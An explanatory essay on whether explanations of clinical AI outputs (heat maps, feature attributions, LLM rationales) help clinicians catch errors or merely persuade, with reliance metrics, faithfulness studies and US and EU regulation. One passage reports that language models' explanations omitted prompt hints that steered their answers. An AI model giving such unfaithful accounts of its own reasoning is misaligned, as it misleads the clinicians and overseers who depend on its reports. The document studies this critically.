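# How explanations of AI outputs change clinicians' reasoning and the weight they give to patients' accounts

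## What AI explanations show clinicians, and how their effects are measured

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician a prediction, diagnosis or recommendation about a particular patient. It includes drug-interaction warnings and risk calculators, as well as newer systems that classify X-rays or draft lists of possible diagnoses. Many of the newer systems use machine learning, in which developers fit a model to thousands of past cases. The resulting calculation involves so many interacting numbers that nobody can follow it by reading it. Developers therefore often add an explanation, which is anything shown with an AI output and presented as the reason for it.

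Researchers long judged clinical AI by the accuracy of its predictions. *SimClinician* (2025), which proposes a simulated setting for studying psychologists who work with AI, instead places the value of clinical AI in how clinicians interpret, accept or override its recommendations under real working pressure. An explanation added after a prediction has been made doesn't change the prediction, so it can only affect what the clinician does with it.

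The running example is an invented patient who arrives at an emergency department breathless. A chest X-ray classifier returns "pneumonia, 80%" and colours a patch at the base of her right lung. She tells the doctor that for weeks she has woken at night short of breath, and that she now sleeps propped up on pillows. Her account suggests heart failure. When someone with a weak heart lies flat, more blood returns to the chest than the heart can pump onward, and fluid seeps into the lungs. Pneumonia more often develops over days, with fever and a cough. The two can look alike on an X-ray, because fluid and infection both whiten the lung, but they need different drugs. Patients sometimes have both conditions, but this one has only heart failure.

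### What appears on the screen

The simplest display is the diagnosis with a confidence score, here 80%. If the score is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 patients who receive it have pneumonia. Whether a score counts as an explanation is a matter of convention. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* (Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2024) lists confidence as one of five kinds of explanation, while *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a prediction with a confidence score as the baseline for comparing richer displays. A score can leave a clinician unsure what to do. One participant interviewed for *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support for medical emergencies, wanted to know whether "medium risk" meant that the system recommended the treatment.

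A feature attribution lists how much each input raised or lowered the output. Suppose a second tool uses the invented patient's electronic record, and its average output across all patients is a 30% chance of pneumonia. In her list, white cell count might add 30 percentage points, low oxygen might add 25, and normal temperature might subtract 5, for a total of 80%. Her pillows appear in the list only if somebody has entered them in a field that the model uses.

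For images, the usual explanation is a heat map, which colours the parts that most influenced the output. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) describes a radiologist who receives an 87% malignancy score for a lung nodule, together with a heat map, but still cannot answer when her patient asks why the computer thinks it is cancer. The map shows which area mattered but not what about it mattered, much as a ranking of features leaves out how the features interacted.

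Some systems retrieve past images that resemble the new one, each with its diagnosis. In the dermatology experiments of Xu and colleagues, the retrieved images all had the diagnosis the AI predicted. A display built this way for the invented patient would show several X-rays of pneumonia and none of heart failure, no matter how closely some heart failure X-rays resembled hers.

The newest kind of explanation is the written rationale, which is now usually generated by a large language model. It is written in ordinary sentences and is the only one of these displays that looks like a colleague's note. For a patient's chest X-ray, it might read, "There is a patch of whitening in the right lower zone, consistent with infection."

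### How software makes an explanation, and why a plausible one may be unfaithful

Most of these explanations are post hoc: a separate procedure constructs them after the model has produced its output. Feature attribution often uses a method called SHAP. The software starts from the model's average output, reveals the patient's features one at a time, records how far each moves the output, and averages those movements over the different orders in which the features could have arrived. (In practice it estimates this average, since the number of orders is enormous.)

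Grad-CAM, a common method for producing heat maps, uses a late layer of an image classifier, where the X-ray is represented as a stack of coarse grids that each respond to some visual pattern. It calculates how much a small change in each grid would change the pneumonia score and uses those sensitivities as weights. It then adds the weighted grids together, sets negative values to zero, and stretches the result over the X-ray. The coloured patches are blurred because the grids are coarse. Setting negative values to zero also means that a region that counts against pneumonia gets no colour.

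To find similar cases, Xu and colleagues compared the classifier's internal numerical summary of the new image with its summaries of the training images and picked the closest. For written rationales, they gave the classifier's diagnosis, right or wrong, to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that handles text and images, and asked it only to write the reasons. GPT-4V could describe the skin in the photograph, but it had no part in the diagnosis and could not report how the classifier had reached it. These experiments were run in 2024, and later models write better prose, but they would have the same limitation if used this way.

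*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language software, distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either quality without the other. The paper gives the example of a separate text generator trained on explanations that people wrote, which produces plausible explanations that may not be faithful.

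When a language model explains its own answer, the explanation can still omit what influenced that answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) recounts experiments in which hints in the prompt steered a model's answer but its explanation never mentioned them. The same review describes a test of medical rationales that deletes one step at a time and counts a step as causal only if the answer changes without it. On 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination, *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that correct answers often had less causally faithful explanations than incorrect ones.

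The colour on a heat map often falls outside the area a radiologist would point to. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) compared Grad-CAM peaks with radiologists' outlines for 520 findings. The peak fell inside the outline 57.5% of the time for one classifier and 38.1% for another, against 88.8% for radiologists asked to mark the most representative point. These figures measure only whether the locations match. A map that misses the outline may still faithfully show a classifier using the wrong part of the image, and *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) points out that a map may hit the outline for reasons unrelated to the prediction.

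That paper uses a more direct test. It covers each cell of a 16-by-16 grid in turn, records how much the classifier's score changes, and compares the resulting map of causes with the heat map. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two maps rank the regions identically. For Grad-CAM on two conventional X-ray classifiers, the paper quotes low earlier values of 0.17 and 0.21. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, applied the same kind of test to models that combine images and language, and called their heat maps "reassuring but not faithful". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every measure of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions.

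In the invented case, the patch at the lung base makes the explanation plausible because pneumonia often develops there. If covering the patch lowered the 80%, that would be evidence that the explanation is faithful.

### Deferring, checking and contesting

The doctor now has two sources that disagree, the AI output and the patient's testimony. Patient testimony is what patients say about their symptoms, history, experience and wishes, treated as evidence. Doctors may discount it for good reasons, such as a patient's faulty memory for dates, or out of prejudice. Philosophers call the second case testimonial injustice.

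Deference means giving the AI output more weight than one's own assessment. If the doctor leans towards heart failure after hearing about the pillows but records pneumonia because the classifier did, she has deferred. Deference can be right, since the classifier may read faint shadows better than she does. Automation bias means following an automated output without adequate checking, so the user repeats its errors. The doctor shows automation bias if she sees "pneumonia" and prescribes antibiotics without asking how the patient sleeps. If she had asked, ordered a blood test for heart strain and then sided with the classifier after seeing the result, she would have deferred without automation bias.

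Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) stress that the person must be able to tell right advice from wrong. A doctor who follows every output is not relying on the AI appropriately, even though she follows all the correct ones.

Contesting an AI output means questioning it for stated reasons, with a real chance of changing the decision. For example, a doctor or patient could contest an output of pneumonia by saying that weeks of breathlessness when lying flat do not fit that diagnosis, and that antibiotics should wait until the heart has been scanned. Clicking "disagree" does not count if nobody reads the response, because it cannot change the decision.

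### Four outcomes, and what the average hides

The AI can be right or wrong, and the clinician can follow it or not. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, use four names for these combinations. The table applies the names to 100 invented patients, first without an explanation and then with one. The AI is right about 80 patients both times. For simplicity, there are only two possible diagnoses, so a clinician who rejects a wrong output always reaches the right diagnosis.

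| Outcome | AI output | Clinician | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct adherence | Right | Follows | 60 | 76 |
| Detrimental overriding | Right | Rejects | 20 | 4 |
| Detrimental adherence | Wrong | Follows | 8 | 16 |
| Corrective overriding | Wrong | Rejects | 12 | 4 |
| **Correct final diagnoses** | | | **72** | **80** |

Average accuracy rises from 72% to 80%, but the clinicians now catch only 4 of the AI's 20 errors, down from 12. The breathless woman's case is one of those 20. The clinicians have become more willing to follow the AI, which raises their average accuracy because the AI is usually right. If a report gave only the average, the explanation would look like a success. Mishra and colleagues make the general point that team accuracy cannot show whether people are adopting correct advice more often or getting better at telling correct advice from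 incorrect advice.

How often people follow the AI is no better as a summary, because the same rate can produce very different accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and that people follow two-thirds of the time. Their accuracy is 100% if they follow it only when it is right, but 33.3% if all the outputs they reject are correct.

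The mix of cases in an experiment matters for the same reason. Xu and colleagues gave each lay participant ten correct AI predictions and two incorrect ones, so five-sixths of any overall average came from cases where following the AI was correct. They also reported results separately for correct and incorrect predictions, and those figures bear on whether explanations help anyone catch an error.

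Even the four outcomes can overstate the AI's influence. A doctor who already suspects pneumonia and then reads "pneumonia" agrees with the output without having relied on it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore infers reliance only where a person's first decision differs from the AI's advice, and computes two shares, each ideally equal to 1. Relative AI reliance is the share of people who switch to the AI's answer, among those who were initially wrong when the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share who keep their own answer, among those who were initially right when the AI was wrong.

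Measuring these shares requires a human-first design, in which clinicians record a judgement before seeing the AI output. In an AI-first design, they see the output first, so there is no earlier judgement to compare with their final one. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) addresses this by comparing people who saw the advice with a control group who judged the same cases without it. This comparison estimates how far the group's judgements moved, but it cannot identify which individuals changed their minds.

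Much of the evidence comes from vignette studies, in which clinicians judge written or recorded cases instead of treating patients. Researchers know the right answer to each case and can control how often the AI errs, but participants can't get answers to their own questions about the patient unless the researchers have provided them. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, so general findings about reliance on AI may not carry over to doctors.

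### Weight of advice

When the judgement is a number, researchers can measure how far it moves. The weight of advice is

(final − initial) / (advice − initial).

Suppose the doctor first puts the chance of pneumonia at 40%, sees the classifier's 80% and settles on 70%. Her weight of advice is (70 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 30 / 40 = 0.75, so she moved three-quarters of the way toward the AI's estimate. A value of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it.

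Values as high as hers are unusual. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets and found that people moved, on average, 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Clinicians' weights fell in a similar range in *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death* (Bruun, White and colleagues, 2022), in which 283 palliative care clinicians estimated patients' chances of surviving two weeks. They gave a mean weight of 0.44 to advice labelled as an algorithm's and 0.31 to identical advice labelled as a colleague's.

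The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. Bruun and colleagues excluded such cases and capped values above 1. Averages can also mislead: if half the doctors ignore the AI and half adopt its figure, the mean is 0.5 although nobody compromised. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* traces this problem to earlier work on advice-taking. Most importantly, the number doesn't show whether the doctor was right to change her estimate. Her 0.75 would be a good response to a correct output, but here it moves her away from a diagnosis of heart failure. The formula also has no term for the patient's account, so it cannot show whether she considered the pillows and found them unconvincing or forgot about them.

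### Why trust and confidence are poor substitutes

Many studies also ask participants how much they trust the system or how confident they feel. The answers help predict whether clinicians will accept a product, but they are weak evidence about judgement because, as Raees and Papangelis observe, people can report high trust in a system that merely agrees with them. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who reviewed ten studies of explanations and clinicians' trust, warn that clinicians can become less accurate by trusting incorrect advice too much or by distrusting correct advice. If the coloured patch makes the doctor more confident that a patient with heart failure has pneumonia, her trust and confidence scores will both rise, and the patient will go home with antibiotics.

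## The case that explanations let clinicians challenge AI, and the laws that assume it

In the invented case, the heat map makes a wrong diagnosis look better founded than it is, but many ethicists and lawmakers expect explanations to help doctors catch such errors. In their view, a doctor who can see what an output rests on can notice that an input is wrong, that the model has used something irrelevant, or that it never received an important fact. She can also give the patient a reason for the diagnosis and take responsibility for it because she has checked it.

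### How an explanation could expose an error

Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) give a full version of this argument in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*. They begin by pointing out that even if a developer tests a system on thousands of patients and finds it highly accurate, it will still be wrong about some people. A doctor can't tell from the accuracy figure whether her patient is one of them.

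Some AI errors are random, caused by noise or recording mistakes in the data. Others are systematic and arise because the patients differ from those in the training data. Amann and colleagues think explanations help mostly with systematic errors, since random ones are much harder to identify. They describe a model from Mount Sinai hospital that used X-rays to identify high-risk patients. It did very well there and much worse elsewhere, because it had learned to recognise the X-ray machine the hospital reserved for its high-risk intensive care patients.

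Amann and colleagues want developers to use explanations to find such faults before a system reaches a hospital, but a doctor could sometimes find one too. If the heat map for the breathless patient coloured a label in the corner of the X-ray instead of her lungs, her doctor could tell without any training in machine learning that the 80% was not to be trusted. The patch at the base of her right lung is a harder case because its location is plausible, so the doctor has no reason to suspect a fault.

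A list of features gives the doctor more information to work with. Amann and colleagues compare AI with laboratory tests, which doctors accept without being able to explain any individual result. Doctors know which chemical reactions produce such results in general, and a ranking of the inputs that matter most across all patients gives them similar knowledge of a model. An AI system can often go further and show which features mattered for one particular patient. In the invented patient's list, white cell count added 30 percentage points to the chance of pneumonia. If the patient takes steroids, which can raise the count without infection, a doctor who knows this has a specific reason to doubt the output. The doctor can't just subtract the 30 points, because SHAP's figures are averages and don't show what the model would have returned for a normal count. The doctor may also notice that the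 list includes nothing about how the patient sleeps.

The argument about responsibility concerns cases where doctor and system disagree. Amann and colleagues cite philosophers who hold that an opaque system doesn't give a doctor good enough grounds to defer to it. Doctors may defer anyway, to avoid blame for overruling a machine that turns out to be right. A doctor who has seen what an output was based on can defend either choice by explaining why she accepted the output or why she thought the white cell count had made it wrong.

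The same knowledge matters for consent. Amann and colleagues give the example of a system designed to maximise survival. A patient who cares more about reducing her suffering may not want the treatment it recommends, but she and her doctor can discuss this only if they know what the system was designed to maximise. Gerdes (2025) warns of a "double paternalism" in which the physician follows a tool that nobody can explain and the patient then follows the physician.

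Interviews show that clinicians want reasons for AI outputs. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a synthesis of qualitative research, reports that people regard explanations as crucial, particularly when an AI result differs from the clinician's judgement. One participant asked, "How does it know?" Another pointed out that clinicians also work in a black box and nobody questions them. In *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools*, an interview study, a clinician wanted to know why a cut-off was 15 and not 20. Interviews like these can't establish that clinicians catch more errors once they have reasons.

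Amann and colleagues argue that doctors should be given available explanations of an AI system's outputs, even if the system has proved accurate. Doctors have always used treatments that work for reasons nobody understands, which could be a reason to accept an accurate system without explanations, but Amann and colleagues don't think this justifies withholding an explanation that is available. They argue that because researchers can now identify at least the main features behind a model's output, withholding them would deliberately weaken a doctor's ability to catch a misclassified patient.

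This reply works only if the available explanations help doctors catch misclassified patients. Amann and colleagues reached their conclusion by analysing concepts and literature, not by testing explanations with doctors. They also accept that explanations constructed after the output are generally less accurate than a model simple enough to read directly, and that doctors will rarely have time to investigate in depth why they disagree with a system. They take the shortage of time as a reason to show more than a bare output, but doctors who are short of time may not study the explanations either.

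### What the patient would need in order to contest the diagnosis

Amann and colleagues want doctor and patient to be able to question the system together, with the doctor doing most of the checking. Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, start from the patient and argue that an AI diagnosis is explainable enough when she can contest it effectively. In their view, a right to disagree is of no use to a patient who knows nothing about how the diagnosis was made. They therefore set out four dimensions of a diagnosis that she might reasonably want to dispute, and thirteen pieces of information she would need to do so.

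The use of her data is one of them. Health records can be out of date, one-sided or wrong, and some of their contents are private. To protect her privacy and health, the patient should be able to learn what types of data the system used and where they came from. The hospital would have to tell the breathless woman that the classifier used only one chest X-ray from that day. She could then point out that it had no information about her nights. If the hospital had used the tool that reads electronic records, she could ask whether anyone had recorded the pillows, and whether the tool used that part of the record.

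Bias is another. A model can treat some groups of patients unfairly because of its training cases or how people labelled them. Ploug and Holm would let the patient ask what the training data were, who labelled them, and what tests for bias the developers ran. She might learn that few of the training X-rays came from women of her age, or that the people who labelled them "pneumonia" had seen only the images, not the final diagnosis. If the answers supported a general suspicion of bias, she would have a right to an investigation of her own case. One way to investigate is to change selected inputs and see whether the result changes.

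The third dimension, performance, has the longest list of requirements. The patient could ask how accurate the system is and how its accuracy was measured, but Ploug and Holm think this wouldn't be enough for her to contest the diagnosis. Knowing that a classifier is wrong about one patient in five doesn't help her argue that it is wrong about her. She also needs the key indicators behind the diagnosis, the alternatives with their probabilities, and what would make the hospital reconsider. In her case, the key indicator would be the whitened patch, and the main alternative would be heart failure. The hospital might tell her that it would reconsider if a blood test showed strain on the heart. A classifier trained only to score pneumonia doesn't produce a probability for heart failure, so the doctor would have to estimate it.

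Finally, the patient should be able to contest how the hospital divided the work between staff and software. The system might have screened her X-ray before anyone looked at it, offered a second opinion, or made a diagnosis that a doctor only approved. Ploug and Holm include this dimension because decision support can improve a clinician's performance but also lead to over-reliance and loss of skill. The hospital would have to say what the AI did, what the staff did, and who is responsible for the diagnosis. If the breathless woman learned that no radiologist had read her X-ray and that the doctor saw "pneumonia, 80%" before taking her history, she could ask for someone to review her case without seeing the score.

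Ploug and Holm would require clinicians to tell every patient only that an AI system gave advice and that the clinician used it. Developers and hospitals must have the rest of this information ready in case a patient asks, and hospitals must train staff to help patients understand it. They don't require that anyone be able to follow the model's calculation step by step, a requirement that would rule out many of the most accurate models. They accept that human diagnosticians are also opaque and should face comparable requirements, although asking for a doctor's "training data" would make no sense.

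A heat map or a feature attribution supplies only one of the thirteen items, the key indicators. Most of the others concern medical records, testing and staffing, and a hospital could supply them without any technique for explaining a model. For the breathless woman, the most useful item may be that the classifier was given only her X-ray. The key indicators also have to be the ones the classifier actually used. If the patch wasn't what raised the score, she and her doctor could spend the consultation disputing a reason that played no part in it. *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, a later paper by Ploug and Holm (2025), states in its full title that current concepts of explainability "cannot accommodate patient interests". Their case for contesting AI is therefore weak support for the displays that developers usually add.

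### Early evidence measured trust

Researchers were slow to test whether explanations expose AI errors to clinicians. Much of the early work measured trust, on the assumption that doctors were not using accurate systems because they couldn't see how they worked. Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed ten studies from March 2023 or earlier. Five found that explanations raised trust, three found no clear effect, and two found that explanations could raise or lower trust, depending on how clear and coherent they were.

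Most of the ten studies were small, including one with two physicians, and all had at least a moderate risk of bias. The largest surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan, who were more inclined to trust and use AI if they found its results explainable. In a study of pathologists, 70% agreed that explanations had increased their trust and about 10% disagreed. Both results are self-reported attitudes, which a physician can hold without ever having used an explanation to reject an output.

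Even a large and reliable rise in trust would not be good evidence for the view Amann and colleagues defend. If explanations expose errors, a doctor's trust should rise when the AI's grounds are sound and fall when they are unsound. An average over both kinds of case hides that difference. None of the ten studies tried to establish how much trust was appropriate.

Two of them did look at what clinicians do with explanations. In the first, researchers interviewed 16 physicians and pharmacists about cancer prescribing. Some skipped the explanations because they were long, delayed the decision or seemed irrelevant. Others misunderstood them or used them only to confirm what they already thought. The same team then studied 41 practitioners, who became more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations but no better at identifying the incorrect ones. This study was small, and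 later experiments on wrong advice test the point more directly.

### The US exemption for software that a clinician can check

By the time those studies appeared, the idea was already part of American law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software for diagnosing or treating disease can count as one. In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which takes some decision support out of that category. As FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains, software that meets the criteria is not a device. There are four, and the software must meet all of them:

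1. Its purpose does not include acquiring, processing or analysing a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from another measuring system.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional.
4. Its purpose includes enabling that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them when she decides about a patient.

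The fourth criterion follows the same reasoning as Amann and colleagues' argument. If a professional can examine the grounds for the software's output, the law treats her judgement as the safeguard and does not regulate the software.

Because of the other criteria, that safeguard doesn't apply to much of clinical AI. The chest X-ray classifier fails the first criterion because it analyses an image, and even a faithful heat map could not make it exempt. Software that interprets heart tracings, genetic sequences or continuous glucose monitor readings fails for similar reasons. Software that gives its recommendations to patients also fails, because patients are not health care professionals. Software that fails a criterion remains under FDA's authority as a device, but failing does not make it unlawful.

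A tool that worked from the patient's symptoms might fare better. FDA's current guidance, transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), gives the example of software that suggests possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values for a professional to review. A program would resemble this example if it listed both heart failure and pneumonia for a patient who had been breathless when lying flat for weeks. But FDA does not accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review. It could well take the same view of a tool for breathless patients in an emergency department.

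FDA issued this guidance on 6 January 2026 to replace a 2022 version, then replaced it with another edition on 29 January. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the changes as incremental. FDA now says that it will not enforce device requirements against software that offers a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. According to the National Law Review, FDA also removed most of the language under which software for time-critical use automatically failed the third criterion, and added urgency to its discussion of the fourth. Urgency thus became mainly a question of whether the professional has a real opportunity to check the recommendation.

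To meet the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that developers state what the software is for, which professionals should use it and for which patients. They should identify the inputs and describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it is based on and how well it performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the output should also show relevant facts and gaps, such as a missing test result. FDA's example of software that fails the criterion is a tool that recommends follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers told users that it was trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, but they didn't adequately disclose the inputs or the variables that most influenced each recommendation.

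These recommendations all concern what the developer discloses. The statutory test is what the software is intended to enable, and FDA asks for little evidence that clinicians actually review the basis and reach better decisions. It says only that developers may need to carry out usability testing "in some cases". The guidance isn't binding, and developers may use other approaches. FDA thinks automation bias increases when a professional has no time to consider other information. Its remedy is to exclude urgent uses and make sure that other users have enough information. That would be adequate if people with time and information stopped over-relying on software, which experiments can test.

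A separate federal rule, HTI-1, covers predictive tools in electronic health records. The Department of Health and Human Services finalised it in early 2024 as part of its programme for certifying record software. Developers who supply a predictive tool with certified software must give users access to information about it, including what data they trained it on and how they validated it. This resembles the information Ploug and Holm require about bias and performance, but it goes to clinicians and hospitals instead of patients. Developers do not have to show that clinicians who read it catch more of the tool's errors. In December 2025 the department proposed removing these disclosure requirements. The proposal has no effect until the department issues a final rule.

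### The EU AI Act

European law gives explanations a wider role. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes heavy requirements on systems it classes as high-risk, including much diagnostic software, because that software is regulated as a medical device. Three of the Act's articles are relevant to explanations.

Article 13 requires the companies that supply these systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover a system's accuracy, its foreseeable risks and, where applicable, any features that help to explain its output. The supplier of the X-ray classifier would have to tell the hospital how often a "pneumonia" result is wrong and in which patients. The article doesn't prescribe a heat map or any other form of explanation.

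Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override it, and remain aware of automation bias, a term the article uses explicitly. Neither article requires testing whether clinicians can identify wrong outputs, so a supplier could provide clear instructions and an override button without knowing whether any doctor would use the button at the right moment.

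Article 86 lets someone whom a decision significantly and adversely affects ask the organisation that made it for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Ankolekar treats the Act as a legal basis for patients to seek explanations of AI-driven medical recommendations, but in the text adopted in 2024, Article 86 covers only the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Medical devices count as high-risk through the EU's product safety laws instead, so being a medical device does not bring a system within the article. The breathless woman could not use Article 86 to ask about the X-ray classifier, though she might be able to use it to ask about software that determined how soon the emergency department saw her, because Annex III includes emergency patient triage.

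Ankolekar's other possibility is the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU privacy law on which Ploug and Holm based their right to contest. Article 22 protects people against significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Ankolekar points out that this does not cover most clinical AI, because a clinician formally makes the decision. A doctor who merely approves the classifier's output could therefore weaken the patient's claim to an explanation, even though lawmakers required human involvement to protect patients.

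The EU has also postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties through the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, the category in which the 2024 text placed medical devices.

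When the duties apply, hospitals will have to work out what counts as a meaningful explanation, because neither the AI Act nor the privacy law defines one for clinical practice. Ankolekar suggests judging an explanation by whether the patient can say, after the consultation, what the system recommended, how confident it was, what its main limitations were and what alternatives she had.

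## The case that explanations persuade more than they inform, and that testing matters more

Ethicists and lawmakers who favour explanations expect them to help clinicians judge AI outputs. Critics object to relying on this because, they argue, explanations make advice more convincing whether or not it is right. They also argue that medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody could explain but that trials showed to work, and that doctors can rely on AI if trials show that it works too.

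It is possible to accept either argument and reject the other. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks that explanations added to opaque models must be wrong, but she wants medicine to use models simple enough to read, however well the opaque ones perform in tests. Conversely, a hospital manager might find heat maps informative and still think that only test results justify using a system. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) make both arguments in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. The philosopher Sune Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, sets out their case and replies to it. (He is not the Holm who writes with Ploug.)

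### How a reason can persuade without informing

People can find a reason convincing even when it contains no information. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) describes a 2019 experiment by Eiband and colleagues on "placebic" explanations, which offer no insight into a recommendation. Participants said they trusted the system to a similar degree whether they received placebic or genuine explanations. A placebic explanation for the breathless woman might read, "The system reports pneumonia because its analysis of the X-ray indicated pneumonia."

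Trust ratings are weak evidence about decisions, but Mishra and colleagues found a related effect on decisions themselves. They asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI that combined two assessments, one based on photographs and one on specifications. Participants followed the combined advice more often when they could see that the two assessments agreed, even though the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether the assessments agreed or not. Seeing the assessments disagree did not change what participants decided. Written explanations also made people follow the advice more often. That improved their accuracy, because the AI was usually right, but they became no better at detecting its errors.

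Agreement between two sources is often good evidence outside an experiment, so the participants' habit was sensible, though it failed here. They were also pricing cars, so experiments with doctors and medical students are a more direct test of what happens in a clinic.

An unfaithful explanation may persuade as well as a faithful one. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched a model completely would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore differ from the model somewhere. Hatherley and colleagues also cite a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues, in which explanation methods produced reassuring results even for untrained models. *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias*, a 2026 review of AI for children's heart rhythms, describes how slight noise in a heart tracing, or a small movement of a lead, can greatly shift the segment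 highlighted as the reason for a diagnosis without changing the diagnosis.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, add that the software producing an explanation is usually opaque too. The doctor sees an appealing picture, but she would need grounds for trusting that software to know that the picture represents the classifier. An explanation of the software would raise the same problem.

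Holm replies that scientists learn from simplified models all the time. The ideal gas law misdescribes real gases, yet it helps people understand them. The comparison is fair, but chemists know roughly at which pressures and temperatures the law breaks down, while the doctor doesn't know which X-rays her heat map gets wrong. Holm accepts that explanation methods have yet to reach the standard of well-tested scientific models, but thinks it too early to assume that they can't.

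Even a perfectly faithful heat map would leave the doctor to work out what the classifier had found in the coloured area. Ghassemi and colleagues press this problem, which Holm calls the interpretability gap. The doctor sees colour at the base of the right lung, remembers that pneumonia often develops there, and concludes that the classifier recognised an infection. But it may have responded to fluid, the edge of the heart, or a pattern that has no medical name. Because people tend to confirm what they already believe, she is likely to attribute her own reasoning to the classifier. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) proposes more generally that people turn an explanation into a story, using the everyday concepts with which they make sense of behaviour, and that many explanation methods omit information the story needs. Babic and colleagues (2021) call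 what users are left with "ersatz understanding", quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*.

The way researchers evaluate explanations can make this worse. According to *The XAI alignment problem* (2023), people who assess explanations most often assess their plausibility. A developer who keeps whichever display users find most convincing may be selecting for persuasiveness. Asking clinicians how much an explanation helped may not reveal the problem either. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) cite Nagendran and colleagues, who found no correlation between how useful clinicians said explanations were and how much the explanations influenced them.

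### Where the persuasion argument is weaker

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, answer that the interpretability gap is mostly a problem with images. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so a doctor can't tell whether the shape she recognises is the one the model used. Entries in a health record have clear meanings, so if a tool lists a patient's glucose and body mass index as the main reasons for its output, a clinician may be able to judge whether those reasons make sense.

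This reply is good but limited. A doctor who knows that steroids raise the white cell count can use that knowledge to assess a feature attribution, but not a coloured patch. She still has to assume that the list of features accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Cinà and colleagues acknowledge that different explanation techniques can give inconsistent results for the same model.

They also argue that misuse is no reason to abandon a tool. They note that many researchers misunderstand p-values, the figures used to judge whether a result could be due to chance, and say the remedy is better training, not an end to significance testing. But training doctors to recognise an unfaithful heat map is harder than teaching researchers what a p-value means, because an unfaithful map may look just like a faithful one.

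Defenders of explanations can reply most directly with an experiment by Senoner and colleagues (2024), reported by Hatherley and colleagues, in which radiologists used an AI system to find lung lesions on chest X-rays. With heat maps, the radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than with the system's output alone. Those who had explanations were also more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones. Mishra and colleagues saw the opposite, but this experiment shows that not every explanation merely persuades. Hatherley and colleagues ask for more research on when explanations have these benefits.

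They also make a point that doesn't depend on accuracy. Human experts often give reasons that don't describe how they reached a judgement, and others rely on those reasons anyway. The comparison is imperfect, since a doctor can question a colleague about her reasons but can't question a heat map.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and they still prescribe lithium as a mood stabiliser without an agreed explanation of why it works. People who argue that testing matters more than explanation treat these drugs as precedents for AI. Holm calls their position the Validation View, which is that clinicians are justified in using a system's output if the system has passed the standards used for the safety and reliability of drugs and devices. He cites Ghassemi and colleagues and the philosopher Alex John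 London (2019) for the comparison with drugs.

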